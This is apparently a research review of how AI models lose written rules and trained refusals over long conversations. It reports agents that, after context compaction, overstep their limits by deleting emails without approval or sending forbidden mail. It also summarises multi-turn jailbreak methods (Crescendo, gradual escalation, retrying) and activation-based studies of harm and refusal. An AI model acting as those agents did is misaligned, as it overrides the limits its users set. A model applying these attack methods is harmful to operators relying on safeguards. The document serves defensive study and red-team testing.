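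There is a similar hint in the persona study, where Leins and colleagues left out mild and default personas because earlier work had found negligible drift in them. The persona that fades is a student with strong symptoms, who writes very differently from the way a chat model normally does. If this holds more widely, the rules most likely to lose force are those that oppose what the model would do anyway. The shop's rule would be one of them, since it tells an assistant with a strong habit of answering questions not to answer one.

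### When software removes the rule

Compaction replaces older text with a summary, and if the summary leaves out the rule, the rule no longer has any attention weight. Agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as email or a database, depend on compaction because their work produces so much text.

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested seven models as agents with one standing rule, such as never to send email outside the company. After some routine work, the models received a request that the rule forbade. With the full history, no model broke the rule. After a single compaction, in which the software summarised the history, they broke it in 30 per cent of runs, ranging from 0 per cent for GLM-5.1 to 59 per cent for DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi-K2.5. Models that never received the rule did what it forbade in 47 per cent of runs.

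Compaction changes both the length and the contents of the text, so Chen used GLM-5.1 to separate the two effects. The model never broke the rule when given a long, uncut history. It broke the rule 60 per cent of the time when given a summary that omitted it, and never when the rule was restored to the same summary. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) made the same comparison on a different set of tasks and found a larger gap. Agents overstepped their limits in 87 per cent of runs with a summary that left the limits out, but in none with the full history or a summary that kept them.

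Whether the rule holds therefore depends heavily on which model writes the summary. GLM-5.1 looked immune in Chen's main test because its own summaries usually kept the rule. When DeepSeek's model wrote the summary, GLM-5.1 broke the rule 53 per cent of the time. The share of summaries that kept the rule also depended on length, falling from 88 to 23 per cent as Chen cut the limit from 300 words to 15. The main experiment used a tight limit, so an operator who allows longer summaries should see a violation rate below 30 per cent.

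An agent may still break a lost rule after the user restates it. In *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), an agent was told to review an inbox and suggest deletions, but not to act until the user approved. It deleted nothing before compaction in 100 sessions. After compaction it deleted emails in 30, and in 28 of those the summary had dropped the order. When the user restated the order right after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions, which missing text can't explain. The comparison between behavior before and after compaction isn't quite fair, because the agent received a message after compaction telling it to continue, which may have encouraged it to act.

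Summaries also lose prohibitions more often than other instructions. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) gave coding agents three kinds of rules and a summarising prompt that asked for the user's constraints. GPT-5.3-Codex lost an average of 2.73 of the three per compaction, GPT-5.4 lost 1.76 and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 0.51. In 44 real coding sessions, about 81 per cent of the users' constraints survived, but compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what not to do about six times as often as descriptions of what to build. An agent that forgets what it is building can check its files, but the files hold no record of a prohibition.

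The shop is safe from this as long as its rule stays in a system prompt that the software keeps out of the summary. In Chen's tests, compaction caused no extra violations of rules in a preserved system message. It raised the violation rate by 50 percentage points when the same rule came from a user's instruction, 45 when it came from the agent's stored memory, and 33 when it came from a tool's output. All four compaction studies appeared between June and October 2026. Three counted violations, and nearly all the violations followed a summary that had dropped the rule. All four studies concern agents, so there is still little evidence on ordinary customer chats.

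### Do trained refusals fade as well?

A refusal that a model learned in training has no tokens in the conversation, so π(t) has nothing to add up and a summary has nothing to leave out. Chen's results fit this. Compaction raised violations by an average of 50 percentage points in the five tasks that used arbitrary company rules, such as a ban on emails in any language but English, and by an average of 6 points in the other four, which used rules that models tend to respect without being told. Of those four, the increase was zero for disclosing a customer's social security number and for switching off security logs, but 10 points for reading a secret access key and 14 for deleting a company's live data.

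Chen tested whether a trained refusal can stand in for a missing rule, though, not whether the refusal itself weakens in a long conversation. Some evidence suggests that it does. Chen cites Hadeliya and colleagues (2025), who found that refusals become unstable in agents with long contexts. The three open models that Salmani and Lewis tested gave far fewer safe replies late in a hostile conversation than at its start. Attention may be involved here too. Du, Mo and colleagues found in *Multi-Turn Jailbreaking Large Language Models via Attention Shifting* that successful multi-turn jailbreaks disperse a model's attention on words associated with harm, especially in its own earlier replies. However, π(t) doesn't measure attention to harmful content.

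A trained refusal can thus fail in a long conversation even when no one has diluted or deleted anything, but it survives a bad summary better than a written rule does. The shop can't count on that protection for its discount code. The code is an arbitrary company secret, so a model that has lost the instruction to keep it secret may have no other reason to refuse.

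## Whether the model misses the harm or fails to refuse it

When a trained refusal fails late in a conversation, "distraction" could mean two things. The model may have lost track of the harmful aim and processed the last request like any harmless one. Or the aim may still be present in its computation but no longer lead to a refusal. Researchers can't tell which happened from the transcript, because the harmful reply reads the same either way. They therefore study open models, whose weights anyone can download, and examine the numbers these models compute as they produce a reply.

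### Harm and refusal as directions

As a model processes a text, each layer produces a long list of numbers for every token, known as the token's activations. To find a trace of harm in them, researchers run the model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, and average the activations for each set at one layer and one token position. The difference between the two averages is a direction:

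v = μ(harmful) − μ(harmless).

A new request with activations x then gets a score for how far it lies along that direction:

score = x · v / |v|.

Suppose a toy model has two numbers per token instead of thousands. If the harmful average is (4, 5) and the harmless average is (1, 1), then v = (3, 4) and its length |v| is 5. The harmful average scores 6.4 and the harmless one 1.4. A new request with activations (2, 3) scores 3.6, slightly closer to the harmless average's score.

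Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, used this method on 13 open chat models. Erasing the direction from a model's activations largely stopped the model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. With the direction added, one Gemma model declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous. The direction therefore has a causal effect on refusal.

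But the harmful requests in such a comparison are also the ones the model refuses, so the direction could represent harm, refusal or both. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, separated the two by examining harmful requests that models had accepted and harmless ones they had refused. Activations at the last token of the user's message grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful, while those a few tokens later, at the end of the markers that close the message, grouped mainly by whether the model would refuse.

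The researchers then asked the models whether a harmless request could cause harm, with "Certainly" or "No" as the possible answers. Pushing the activations along the harm direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing them along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". This suggests that the two directions are different.

Researchers can use separate readings for harm and refusal to tell whether a model missed the harm or failed to refuse it. Both faults occur in single-message jailbreaks. Zhao and colleagues found that persuasive rewording sometimes moved the harm reading to the harmless side. Other methods lowered the refusal reading, while the harm reading stayed high in some cases. *SafeDepth* (2026) reports the failure to refuse in 62 of 200 harmful prompts, which read as dangerous at an intermediate layer but still led to a harmful answer. Training may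 partly explain these faults. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) reports that training after the initial text training mostly strengthens the computation that produces a refusal, and does less for the recognition of harm.

### What AUROC measures

Studies of longer conversations often report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful input scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. A score that separates the two groups perfectly has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

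Suppose three harmful conversations score 6, 4 and 3, and three harmless ones score 5, 2 and 1. The harmful conversation scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs of one harmful and one harmless conversation, so the AUROC is 7/9, or about 0.78.

AUROC depends only on how the scores are ranked. If all six scores dropped by 4, the AUROC would still be 0.78, but a detector that flags every score above 3.5 would go from catching two of the three harmful conversations to catching none. A high AUROC also doesn't show that the information affects the model's reply.

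### The harm signal during multi-turn attacks

Husieva and Alvarez (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, applied these tools to Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They generated attacks of up to ten turns with Crescendo, ActorAttack and X-Teaming, using GPT-4o as the attacker. At each turn they gave the model one of four versions of the context:

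- the whole conversation so far;
- the latest user message alone;
- the harmful request in its original wording, after harmless filler turns that matched a real attack in number and length;
- the whole conversation packed into a single user message.

They computed harm directions from 100 harmful goals, each paired with a harmless goal on the same topic, and tested the directions on 50 harmful and 50 harmless goals from another collection.

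Harmful and harmless conversations became easier to separate in later turns, most clearly for Crescendo and ActorAttack. The whole conversation gave the best separation, and removing the history or packing everything into one message generally made it worse. If the models were losing track of the attacker's aim over the turns, the separation should have shrunk. Length alone doesn't explain the result, because the whole attack gave a stronger signal than a harmful request after filler of the same length.

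The harm directions aligned only weakly with a direction related to refusal. Husieva and Alvarez conclude that multi-turn attacks do not succeed by suppressing the model's internal representation of harm. They think the model represents the harmful aim but still complies with the request.

The first half of that conclusion is better supported than the second, but even the first half is open to doubt. An attack that approaches its target in small steps must eventually get close to it, so later messages may simply be more explicit, as Husieva and Alvarez suggest. Their harmless test goals include how to cook a turkey in a roasting bag and who sits on the US Supreme Court. A direction could separate those from a request for a phishing page based on little more than topic.

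Husieva and Alvarez measured refusal indirectly. They computed their refusal-related direction from the difference between successful and failed attacks, counting an attack as successful if a judge gave the final reply at least 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. An attack can fail because the model refuses, but also because it gives a vague or useless answer. Weak alignment between the harm and refusal-related directions is also what one would expect by default, since two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to right angles, and noise in either estimate pushes the measured angle closer to 90 degrees. The result fits a separation between harm and refusal, but a poor measurement of refusal could produce a similar result.

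### Replies that read as harmless

An earlier study seems to suggest the opposite. In *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025) examined five successful Crescendo attacks that they carried out by hand. They used Llama-3-8B and a version of it with circuit breakers, extra training meant to disrupt the model's activations when it starts to produce harmful text.

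The researchers kept the final harmful reply fixed and varied how much of the preceding conversation the model received with it. A classifier trained on the model's activations from ordinary single-turn exchanges then labelled each token of the reply harmful or harmless. It was more than 99 per cent accurate on new single-turn examples. The classifier usually labelled many more tokens harmful when the context was only the last turn than when it was the last two, and the share tended to keep falling as the researchers restored earlier turns. The share rose sharply when they replaced the whole conversation with a direct request for the same content. Since the reply was always the same, the change had to come from the context.

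Bullwinkel and colleagues infer that Crescendo keeps the model in a "benign" region throughout, which would mean that the model misses the harm. No single message contains much explicit harm, so each reply continues from a harmless-looking state, and by the last turn the conversation contains everything the model needs to produce the harmful output.

The model's own earlier replies contributed less than one might expect. When the researchers blocked the final reply from drawing on them, the share of harmful tokens rose in some attacks and hardly changed in others. Presenting the earlier conversation as one user message made almost no difference, so the labels marking who wrote each message seem to have mattered little.

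### Do the two findings conflict?

Husieva and Alvarez read the activations at the end of the user's message, while Bullwinkel and colleagues read them across the model's reply. So both results could be right if the signs of harm in the input fade before or during the reply.

Work on other jailbreaks makes this less convincing as a general explanation. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured harm and refusal in both the prompt and the reply for three attacks: giving the model a persona, having another model reword the request, and disguising the request as code. Reworded requests read as harmless in the prompt but harmful in the reply. The persona attack read as harmful in both places, and the code attack read as harmless in the prompt and only moderately harmful in the reply. So the harm signal in these attacks tended to return or persist while the model wrote. *HARC* didn't include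 Crescendo in this analysis, and Crescendo's replies may differ because they continue a long, harmless-looking conversation.

Differences in measurement explain more. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained their classifier on single-turn examples and counted the tokens on the harmful side of a fixed boundary. Husieva and Alvarez got their best results with a direction computed from multi-turn conversations, and they measured separation by AUROC, which doesn't change if the scores of harmful and harmless conversations all shift by the same amount. In the example with six scores, lowering every score by 4 puts them all on the harmless side of the detector's boundary without changing their ranking. A long conversation could shift scores in a similar way. Husieva and Alvarez also found that a harm direction learned from single requests separated the conversations less consistently than one learned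 from the attacks.

If that is right, the choice between missing the harm and failing to refuse it is too simple. The activations may contain information about the harmful aim, but in a different form from the one a blunt request produces, and the model's safety training may work mainly on the blunt-request form. Results for circuit breakers fit this idea. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that circuit breakers held a range of single-turn attacks to an average success rate of 3.8 per cent, but automated Crescendo attacks still succeeded 54.2 per cent of the time, compared with 64.2 per cent against the original model.

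The studies still disagree about the effect of packing the conversation into a single message, which barely changed the readings in the 2025 study but generally weakened the separation in the 2026 one. To find out whether the yardstick or the place of measurement explains the difference, researchers would have to apply both yardsticks at both places to the same conversations.

### A refusal signal that falls at once

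The distraction explanation suggests a gradual process. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the refusal signal turn by turn in *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction*. They built a test framework called STAR, which assigns the model a role and then adapts each message to its replies. In Llama-3-8B, a plain harmful request scored 2.35 along the refusal direction at the last layer. In the STAR conversation, the score was 0.13 after the first turn, 0.08 after the second and −0.0081 after the third.

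About 94 per cent of the fall had therefore happened by the end of the first turn. Li, Zhang and colleagues describe a decisive opening move followed by small steps, and say that safety can fail without gradual erosion. This fits poorly with the idea that the model fails because its attention wanders over a long chat. But STAR also changes the request in the opening move by softening its wording and adding the role, so the first two scores are for different messages, not the same message at different points in a conversation.

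Li, Zhang and colleagues note that ordinary technical discussions and creative writing also produce low refusal scores, since they contain nothing to refuse. Without a separate measure of whether the model registers harm, a fall in the refusal score could mean either that the model registered the harm and didn't refuse, or that it registered no harm.

Their tests of the conversation history are stronger evidence, because they changed only what came before the final request. The model complied less often when they shuffled the earlier scenes, cut some of them or inserted a refusal. Keeping only the last two scenes reduced compliance more than keeping only the last one, so more text did not simply mean more compliance. These results show that the history and its order affect the outcome. It is less clear how far they apply to an ordinary chat, because STAR replaces refusals in the stored history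 with harmless stand-ins, which a customer of the shop can't do.

### When the aim is scattered

The case that models miss the harm is stronger when no part of the text states the aim. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* tested the same requests intact and scattered in fragments. Models avoided fulfilling the intact requests in 100 per cent of cases without filler and in 95 per cent with 64,000 tokens of it. When they had to assemble the requests from fragments, the figures fell to 55 and 42 per cent. Scattering caused most of the drop, and filler added to it. These figures are based only on replies, so some models may have worked out the aim and complied anyway.

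Guard models give a cleaner example because they only classify text, so a guard that passes a harmful text has failed to detect the harm, not failed to refuse it. *LongGuard* (2026) examined six guard models and found that the attention weight on an unsafe passage fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1 as harmless filler lengthened the text from about 250 tokens to 32,000. The same dilution of attention affects system prompts.

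### How far the readings can be trusted

All the multi-turn readings come from open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial systems. The readings may also reflect something other than harm. *False Sense of Security* (2025) found that classifiers trained on activations relied heavily on phrasing and trigger words, and did poorly at recognising malicious requests once the researchers controlled for those patterns. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier may have responded to some other difference between single-turn and Crescendo text.

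Husieva and Alvarez report correlations and leave causal tests to future work. In one such test, researchers could take a recorded conversation at the turn where the model gives in, raise the harm signal or the refusal signal, and generate the reply again. If raising the harm signal restored the refusal, that would suggest the signal had been too weak. If only raising the refusal signal worked, the fault would more likely lie in the step from detecting harm to refusing. Zhao and colleagues' experiments show that researchers can change the two signals separately in single requests.

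None of this transfers directly to the shop, because its code word is not harmful, so a harm direction has nothing to detect. The refusal direction may not fit either. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed directions for 11 sets of refusals and found that they differed. The directions for safety refusals were closer to one another than to those for refusals over a missing ability or an unclear request. A test for the shop would need to check whether the assistant's activations still represent the order to keep the word secret when it reveals the word. The nearest evidence is Dokme and Heck's work on changed requirements, which traces many errors to mistakes in applying a requirement rather than to losing it.

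## Whether waiting, retrying or steering does the work

Suppose a customer of the shop gets the code word at the tenth turn. Waiting may have worked because the long conversation weakened the rule. Retrying may have worked because ten turns gave the customer ten chances to hit a rare failure, even though the rule was as strong as ever. Or the earlier messages may have steered the conversation to a point where the next reply was likely to contain the word. The transcript ends the same way in all three cases, but a remedy for one cause may not work for another. A limit of five turns per conversation would stop a customer who relies on length, but not one who can steer the assistant in four turns.

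### Why a total success rate cannot separate them

An attack's total chance of success is 1 − ∏ (1 − hₜ), where hₜ is the model's failure rate at turn t and ∏ is the product over all turns. Three imaginary versions of the shop's assistant show how little we can learn from this total.

| Assistant | Failure rate at each turn | Leaks within 5 turns | Leaks within 10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 5.5% throughout | 25% | 43% |
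| Weakening | Rises from 1% to 10%, one point per turn | 14% | 43% |
| Hardening | Falls from 10% to 1%, one point per turn | 34% | 43% |

The weakening and hardening assistants have the same ten-turn total because they have the same ten rates in opposite order. The steady assistant's total differs from theirs by a fraction of a percentage point. An operator who knows only that 43 per cent of ten-turn attacks succeed can't tell whether the assistant weakens as a conversation gets longer.

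The assistants differ in the five-turn column, so testers need to know when each failure happened. But timing alone can't show whether waiting or steering caused the failures, because the failure rate may rise as the model's resistance weakens or as the attacker's messages improve.

### Following the rate from turn to turn

Statisticians use survival analysis to study how the risk of an event changes over time, for example in patients after an operation. The same methods work for conversations, with turns in place of months. If nᵢ conversations reach turn i with the rule intact and dᵢ of them fail there, the Kaplan–Meier estimator, a common method, estimates the failure rate at that turn as dᵢ/nᵢ. It estimates the chance of surviving through turn t as the product of the factors (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ) for all turns up to and including t.

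Dividing by nᵢ matters because some conversations end before the attack succeeds. Suppose 100 customers try to get the code word, 10 succeed at the first turn and 30 give up. Of the 60 who continue, 6 succeed at the second turn. The raw counts fall from 10 to 6, which makes the second turn look safer, but the failure rate is 10 per cent at both turns. The estimated risk over two turns is 19 per cent, compared with 16 per cent if the 16 successes are simply divided by the original 100 customers. The higher estimate assumes that the customers who gave up would have done about as well as those who stayed.

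*SaFeR-Steer* (2026) applies the method to models that handle both images and text, in dialogues of up to ten turns. A dialogue fails at the first reply that scores below 2 on a safety scale from −3 to 3. The share of dialogues without a failure dropped quickly for the original models, often to less than half, and stayed higher after additional safety training. But a constant failure rate of 20 per cent per turn would also leave fewer than half of the dialogues without a failure after four turns, so a steep drop doesn't mean that a model weakens as the dialogue goes on.

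In one attack, the model's failure rate fell with each turn. *PsychJail* (2026) describes an automated attacker that made 543 attempts on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. Its cumulative success rate was 67.2 per cent after one turn, 78.3 after two and 79.7 after three. Among conversations where the model had not yet failed, it therefore failed in 34 per cent at the second turn and 7 per cent at the third. If distraction caused the failures, the rate should have risen. However, the attacker's training favoured early success, so the result is weak evidence about slower attacks.

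A falling success rate doesn't show that the model is becoming more resistant either. Suppose half of all requests have a 20 per cent chance of success at every turn and the other half can never succeed. The overall success rate is 10 per cent at the first turn. The easier requests drop out as they succeed, and by the tenth turn the rate among those left is 2.4 per cent, although none of the remaining requests has become less likely to succeed. If each request's rate is constant, mixing requests with different rates can only lower the overall rate over time, so a rising rate is better evidence that something has changed during the conversations, either the model's resistance or what the attacker sends.

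### Does a commitment wear out?

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) is the most literal test of waiting, though it involves no attacker. It adapts the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one treat now or wait and get two. At each of 20 steps, an AI agent could take one point, which ended the run, or wait for two points at the end. The study covered eight models and 84,540 runs under varied conditions.

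About 6 per cent of the agents took the reward at the first step and about 18 per cent did so at some point, so the average rate at each later step was below 1 per cent. Some models had a nearly flat rate, some had a spike at the start, and others had an early spike followed by a rise near the end, which is the only part of these patterns that resembles a commitment weakening over time.

The agents' written reasons sound more like human impatience. Those that gave in during the last six steps cited tiredness, boredom or accumulated effort in 19.7 per cent of cases, compared with 10.6 per cent for all agents that gave in. Bogdanov and colleagues treat these reasons as text for analysis, not as direct evidence of what caused the choice. A model can write that it is tired of waiting simply because people who are waiting write that. The task allowed the agents to take the reward, so giving in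 was not a jailbreak.

*Time-To-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025), a study with hostile users, suggests that a model's failure depends more on the latest message than on what has built up before it. The study analysed 36,951 turns from nine models. Each conversation began with a question that the model answered correctly. The model then received up to eight follow-ups meant to talk it out of the answer, for example with misleading hints or appeals to expert opinion. The study counted the first wrong answer as the failure.

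Li, Krishnan and Padman measured how far the meaning of each user message shifted from the one before. An abrupt shift sharply raised the failure rate at that turn. A large total of such shifts since the start of the conversation was associated with a lower failure rate, which they interpret as a sign that the model adapts. Selection could produce the same pattern, because a conversation that has survived several abrupt shifts is more likely to involve a question the model knows well. Either way, the result does not support the idea that every change of subject weakens the model a little. The evidence is limited because eight turns is a short conversation and because changing an answer under pressure is a different failure from breaking a restriction.

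### Two hypotheses about long attacks

In their survey of multi-turn jailbreaks, Li, Wulianghai and colleagues give two explanations for why these attacks succeed. The first, the accumulation hypothesis, is that more text in the conversation history weakens the model's safety behaviour, perhaps through attention decay, however the attacker arranges that text. The second, the organisation hypothesis, is that the attacks succeed because of how the attacker arranges the harmful aim across the turns. If this is correct, the arrangement should matter even when the volume of text stays the same.

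Waiting fits the accumulation hypothesis and steering fits the organisation hypothesis, but retrying fits neither very well. Each new request adds text, but it also gives the attacker another chance, which would help even if the model retained nothing between requests. A clean test of accumulation would therefore vary the length of the conversation while keeping the number of restricted requests fixed. The survey's experiments differ slightly from this design.

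### Asking again and escalating

In the first experiment, Li, Wulianghai and colleagues tried three ways of obtaining answers to 100 harmful requests. In the direct approach, they sent the request once. In the persistent approach, they reworded it slightly and resent it after each refusal, up to ten times, with no harmless context. In gradual escalation, they began with safe, related topics and moved towards the request. GPT-4o scored every reply for harmfulness, and an attempt counted as a success if any reply within ten turns scored at least 4 out of 5.

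| Model | Direct request | Persistence | Gradual escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12% | 18% | 71% |
| Llama-3 | 34% | 37% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43% | 45% | 82% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5% | 9% | 44% |

Persistence added between two and six percentage points. With 100 requests, a gain that small on any one model could be due to chance, but all four models showed one. Escalation added at least 39 points on every model.

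Persistence succeeded much less often than it would if each try were independent. If every request had a 12 per cent chance of success with GPT-4o on each try, ten tries would succeed 72 per cent of the time, but the observed rate was 18 per cent. Some requests are evidently less likely to succeed than others, and the model is likely to refuse a request again if it has refused it once. The earlier refusals also stay in the conversation, where they may make the model more likely to keep refusing. Jordan's study of opinion requests found that a refusal in the transcript made some models more compliant and others less so.

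GPT-4o refused about 88 of the 100 direct requests, and ten retries succeeded on only about six of those. That is a success rate of roughly 0.7 per cent per retry. If that rate stayed constant, an attacker would have about a 50 per cent chance of success over 100 turns, so ten retries are too few to rule out that a more persistent attacker would succeed. Nguyen and colleagues also succeeded on half of their requests with 100 tries, though they used a different model, Llama 2-7B, and started a new conversation each time.

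The comparison is strong evidence that escalation does more than use up turns, but weaker evidence against accumulation. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues describe the persistent and escalating conversations as comparable in length, but the same number of turns can contain very different amounts of text, since a refusal is usually shorter than an answer. Persistence also fills the conversation with refusals, which may offset any weakening from length. A better control would place harmless conversation of the same length before a single request.

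### When repetition works nearly as well

The second experiment comes closer to that control. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues put a series of auxiliary questions before each of 50 harmful requests. An existing dataset had labelled these questions by how malicious they were. In one version the level rose from question to question, in another the questions stayed at a low level, and in a third the levels came in random order. The number of turns was the same in all three. These were the success rates on seven open models:

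| Model | Rising level | Low level repeated | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 96% | 96% | 24% |
| Vicuna-13B | 100% | 100% | 28% |
| Qwen2 | 100% | 96% | 94% |
| Mistral | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| ChatGLM | 74% | 66% | 60% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 72% | 48% | 66% |
| Llama-3 | 82% | 46% | 48% |

The rising order came first or tied for first on every model, but its advantage varied. On Llama-3 it succeeded with 18 more of the 50 requests than low-level repetition did. On Qwen2 the difference was two requests, and on both versions of Vicuna there was none. Length may therefore matter more for some models than for others, and for those models a rising order may add little once the conversation is long enough.

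The random order makes that reading doubtful for Vicuna. Those conversations had as many turns as the others but succeeded only about a quarter of the time, so the number of turns can't explain why repetition succeeded so often. It may matter more that every earlier question was mild enough for the model to answer. A random order can put a severe question near the start, and if the model refuses it, the refusal becomes part of the history. The published success rates are compatible with this explanation but don't test it.

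Accumulation is a more plausible explanation for Qwen2's results, because all three versions succeeded at least 94 per cent of the time. But when every rate is that high, no order can do much better than another, and the rates would also be high if the model had little resistance to begin with.

Li, Wulianghai and colleagues say the gap between rising levels and repetition was most pronounced on well-defended models such as ChatGLM and Llama-3. That holds for Llama-3, but ChatGLM's gap was only four requests, smaller than Gemma-2-9B's. The repeated questions still carried some malice, so even this version does not test harmless waiting. In its formal conclusion, the survey appropriately claims only that the advantage is "consistent with a contribution from intent organization beyond accumulated context volume".

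The models in both experiments date from 2024 or earlier (Vicuna came out in 2023 and GPT-4o in 2024), so the percentages are not a good estimate of how often a current assistant would fail. The experiments are more useful for showing that persistent and organised attacks can have very different results over a similar number of turns.

### Retrying with whole conversations

An attacker can also retry by starting a new conversation with a different plan. Even if the attacker steers each conversation, the overall success rate then depends partly on how many conversations the attacker can hold.

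*Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents with an automated attacker that tries up to ten strategies for each harmful task, with up to ten turns per strategy. The paper measures time in strategies, so the agent's failure rate is the chance that a strategy works if all the previous ones have failed. When comparing attacks in different languages, the paper lets each task have its own underlying failure rate, so that a mix of easy and hard tasks doesn't distort the comparison.

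Single requests to Qwen3-Next, an open model, scored an average of 35.1 on a scale of how fully the agent carried out the harmful tasks, where 100 is complete. The average rose to 67.8 with up to five strategies and 72.7 with up to ten. The second five strategies added about five points, and the margins of error overlap. Retrying helps less as it goes on because the remaining tasks are those that several strategies have already failed on. The larger gain, from a single request to five strategies, combines the effects of longer conversations, adaptive messages and several fresh starts, so it is unclear how much of it is due to steering.

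Some of the apparent benefit of sophisticated planning may come from retrying. *MT-JailBench* finds that some attacks lose much of their advantage when all attackers have the same search budget, and that repeated random sampling from one fixed strategy can rival more elaborate ways of generating variety. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues found something similar with ActorAttack, whose success rose as they increased the number of routes it tried from one to five, though the gains levelled off. They think the extra routes mainly raised the chance of finding one that worked. Success fell substantially on all three models they tested when they removed the planned build-up within each route, so retrying didn't account for all of the attack's success.

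### How much of the conversation a successful attack needs

If the length of a conversation weakens a model, an attack should fail without its early turns. Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, tested this on attacks that had already succeeded. They sent only the last few attacker messages, unchanged, in a new conversation, and the model wrote new replies.

The effective horizon is the smallest number of final messages that reaches the same result. If v is the judge's score for the original attack, vₖ is the score after replaying the last k messages, and ε is the largest drop that still counts as the same result, then

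effective horizon = the smallest k for which vₖ ≥ v − ε.

Suppose a customer of the shop obtained the code word with the fifth message. A tester opens a new conversation and sends only that message. If the assistant reveals the word, the effective horizon is one. If it doesn't, the tester sends the fourth and fifth messages in a new conversation, then the last three in another, and so on until the assistant reveals the word. If all five messages fail, the attack has no effective horizon. The tester never rewrites a message or removes one from the middle.

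Wei and colleagues ran X-Teaming, in which several agents plan the attack together, against Llama-3.3-70B on 1,500 harmful requests with a limit of five turns. In the 111 attacks that succeeded at the fifth turn, the effective horizon averaged 51 per cent of the attacker's messages, or about 2.6 of the five. For TROJail, another automated attacker, the averages were about 50 to 60 per cent against a smaller Llama model in attacks of three or more turns.

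The two-turn attacks are easier to interpret because their horizon can only be one turn or two. The horizon averaged 73 per cent of the conversation for X-Teaming and 68 per cent for TROJail, so 54 per cent of the X-Teaming attacks and 64 per cent of the TROJail attacks worked again with only the last message.

The 51 per cent figure is less reliable than it looks because the method itself involves retrying. A five-turn attack has five possible endings to replay, and the shortest one that happens to work sets the horizon. If every replay had the same 20 per cent chance of success, regardless of how many messages it contained, about a third of five-turn attacks would fail in all five replays and have no horizon. The average horizon among the rest would be 51 per cent of the messages. For two-turn attacks, the same assumption gives 72 per cent. Both figures are very close to the reported X-Teaming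 values.

Chance may not explain the replay results, but the averages can't show that the later half of a conversation was needed and the earlier half wasn't. Wei and colleagues suggest repeating the replays to get more robust estimates. With enough replays, testers could compare the success rate for the last message alone with the rate for the full sequence.

Even the lottery explanation would count against the accumulation hypothesis, since a replay with one message would work as often as a replay with five. Under either explanation, many attacks worked again after losing much of the text that was supposed to have worn the model down. The original attacks had at most five turns, so the result doesn't cover longer conversations, where a rule might fade over dozens of turns.

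### Finding the words and using them

Early turns can be useful even when the effective horizon is short. Wei and colleagues stress that recovering an attack is different from discovering it. The attacker wrote the later messages after reading the earlier replies, and might never have found them otherwise. For example, a customer could need eight turns to learn which questions the shop's assistant answers freely, then give a friend two messages that work immediately.

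Steering can therefore work either by changing the text from which the model generates its next reply or by teaching the attacker what to ask. Only the first requires the history to be present at the decisive turn. Kumarappan and Mujoo's experiment with GPT-4o Mini is a clear example of the first, since the final requests about illegal activities almost never succeeded without the earlier turns. Many X-Teaming attacks seem to depend more on the second, because their last messages could work without at least some of the history.

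Some multi-turn attacks still work when their turns are merged into one message. *One-Shot is Enough* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2025) took 537 successful human-written jailbreak conversations and merged the user's messages from each into a single message. The three formats it tested succeeded 59 to 63 per cent of the time on Llama-3-70B, compared with 67 per cent for the original conversations. In a single message, a rule has no time to fade from turn to turn, and there are no earlier replies from the model to build on. The merged attacks that succeeded therefore needed neither, although people had first needed a conversation to work out what to write.

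## How red-team tests find the turn at which a rule fails

A tester has to hold many whole conversations with the shop's assistant to learn how well it guards its code word. Security teams call this red-teaming. People or programs play the attacker so that the developer learns about a weakness before someone exploits it. A multi-turn test can find the turn at which the rule first fails and, with suitable controls, can help explain why.

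### A test from start to finish

The shop first decides what counts as a failure. The assistant might state the code word outright, spell it backwards, or drop enough hints for a stranger to guess it. If the shop decides what counts only after reading the transcripts, it can pick a definition that gives almost any result it likes. Suppose it counts only the word itself, in any spelling.

Next, the test sets a budget, say 200 conversations of at most 20 turns each, with no restarts. Many testers edit a refused message and resend it, and the new version replaces the old one in the conversation, so a turn limit alone doesn't cap the number of messages sent. *MT-JailBench* therefore sets separate limits for turns, retries and interactions, where an interaction is any exchange with the model, including a retry. If the tester may retry each turn three times, a success at turn 2 can take between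 two and eight messages.

The tester then talks to the assistant. A scripted tester sends the same messages whatever the assistant replies, which makes runs easy to repeat and compare. An adaptive tester, human or program, reads each reply before writing the next message, as a real attacker would. *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) used an adaptive program and withheld the judges' scores from it so that it couldn't tailor its messages to the judges.

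The judge checks every reply. When a reply breaks the rule, the tester notes the turn and ends the run. If the tester has to stop at turn 8 with the word still safe, the run counts as holding for eight turns, not 20. The shop can calculate the per-turn failure rate from these records.

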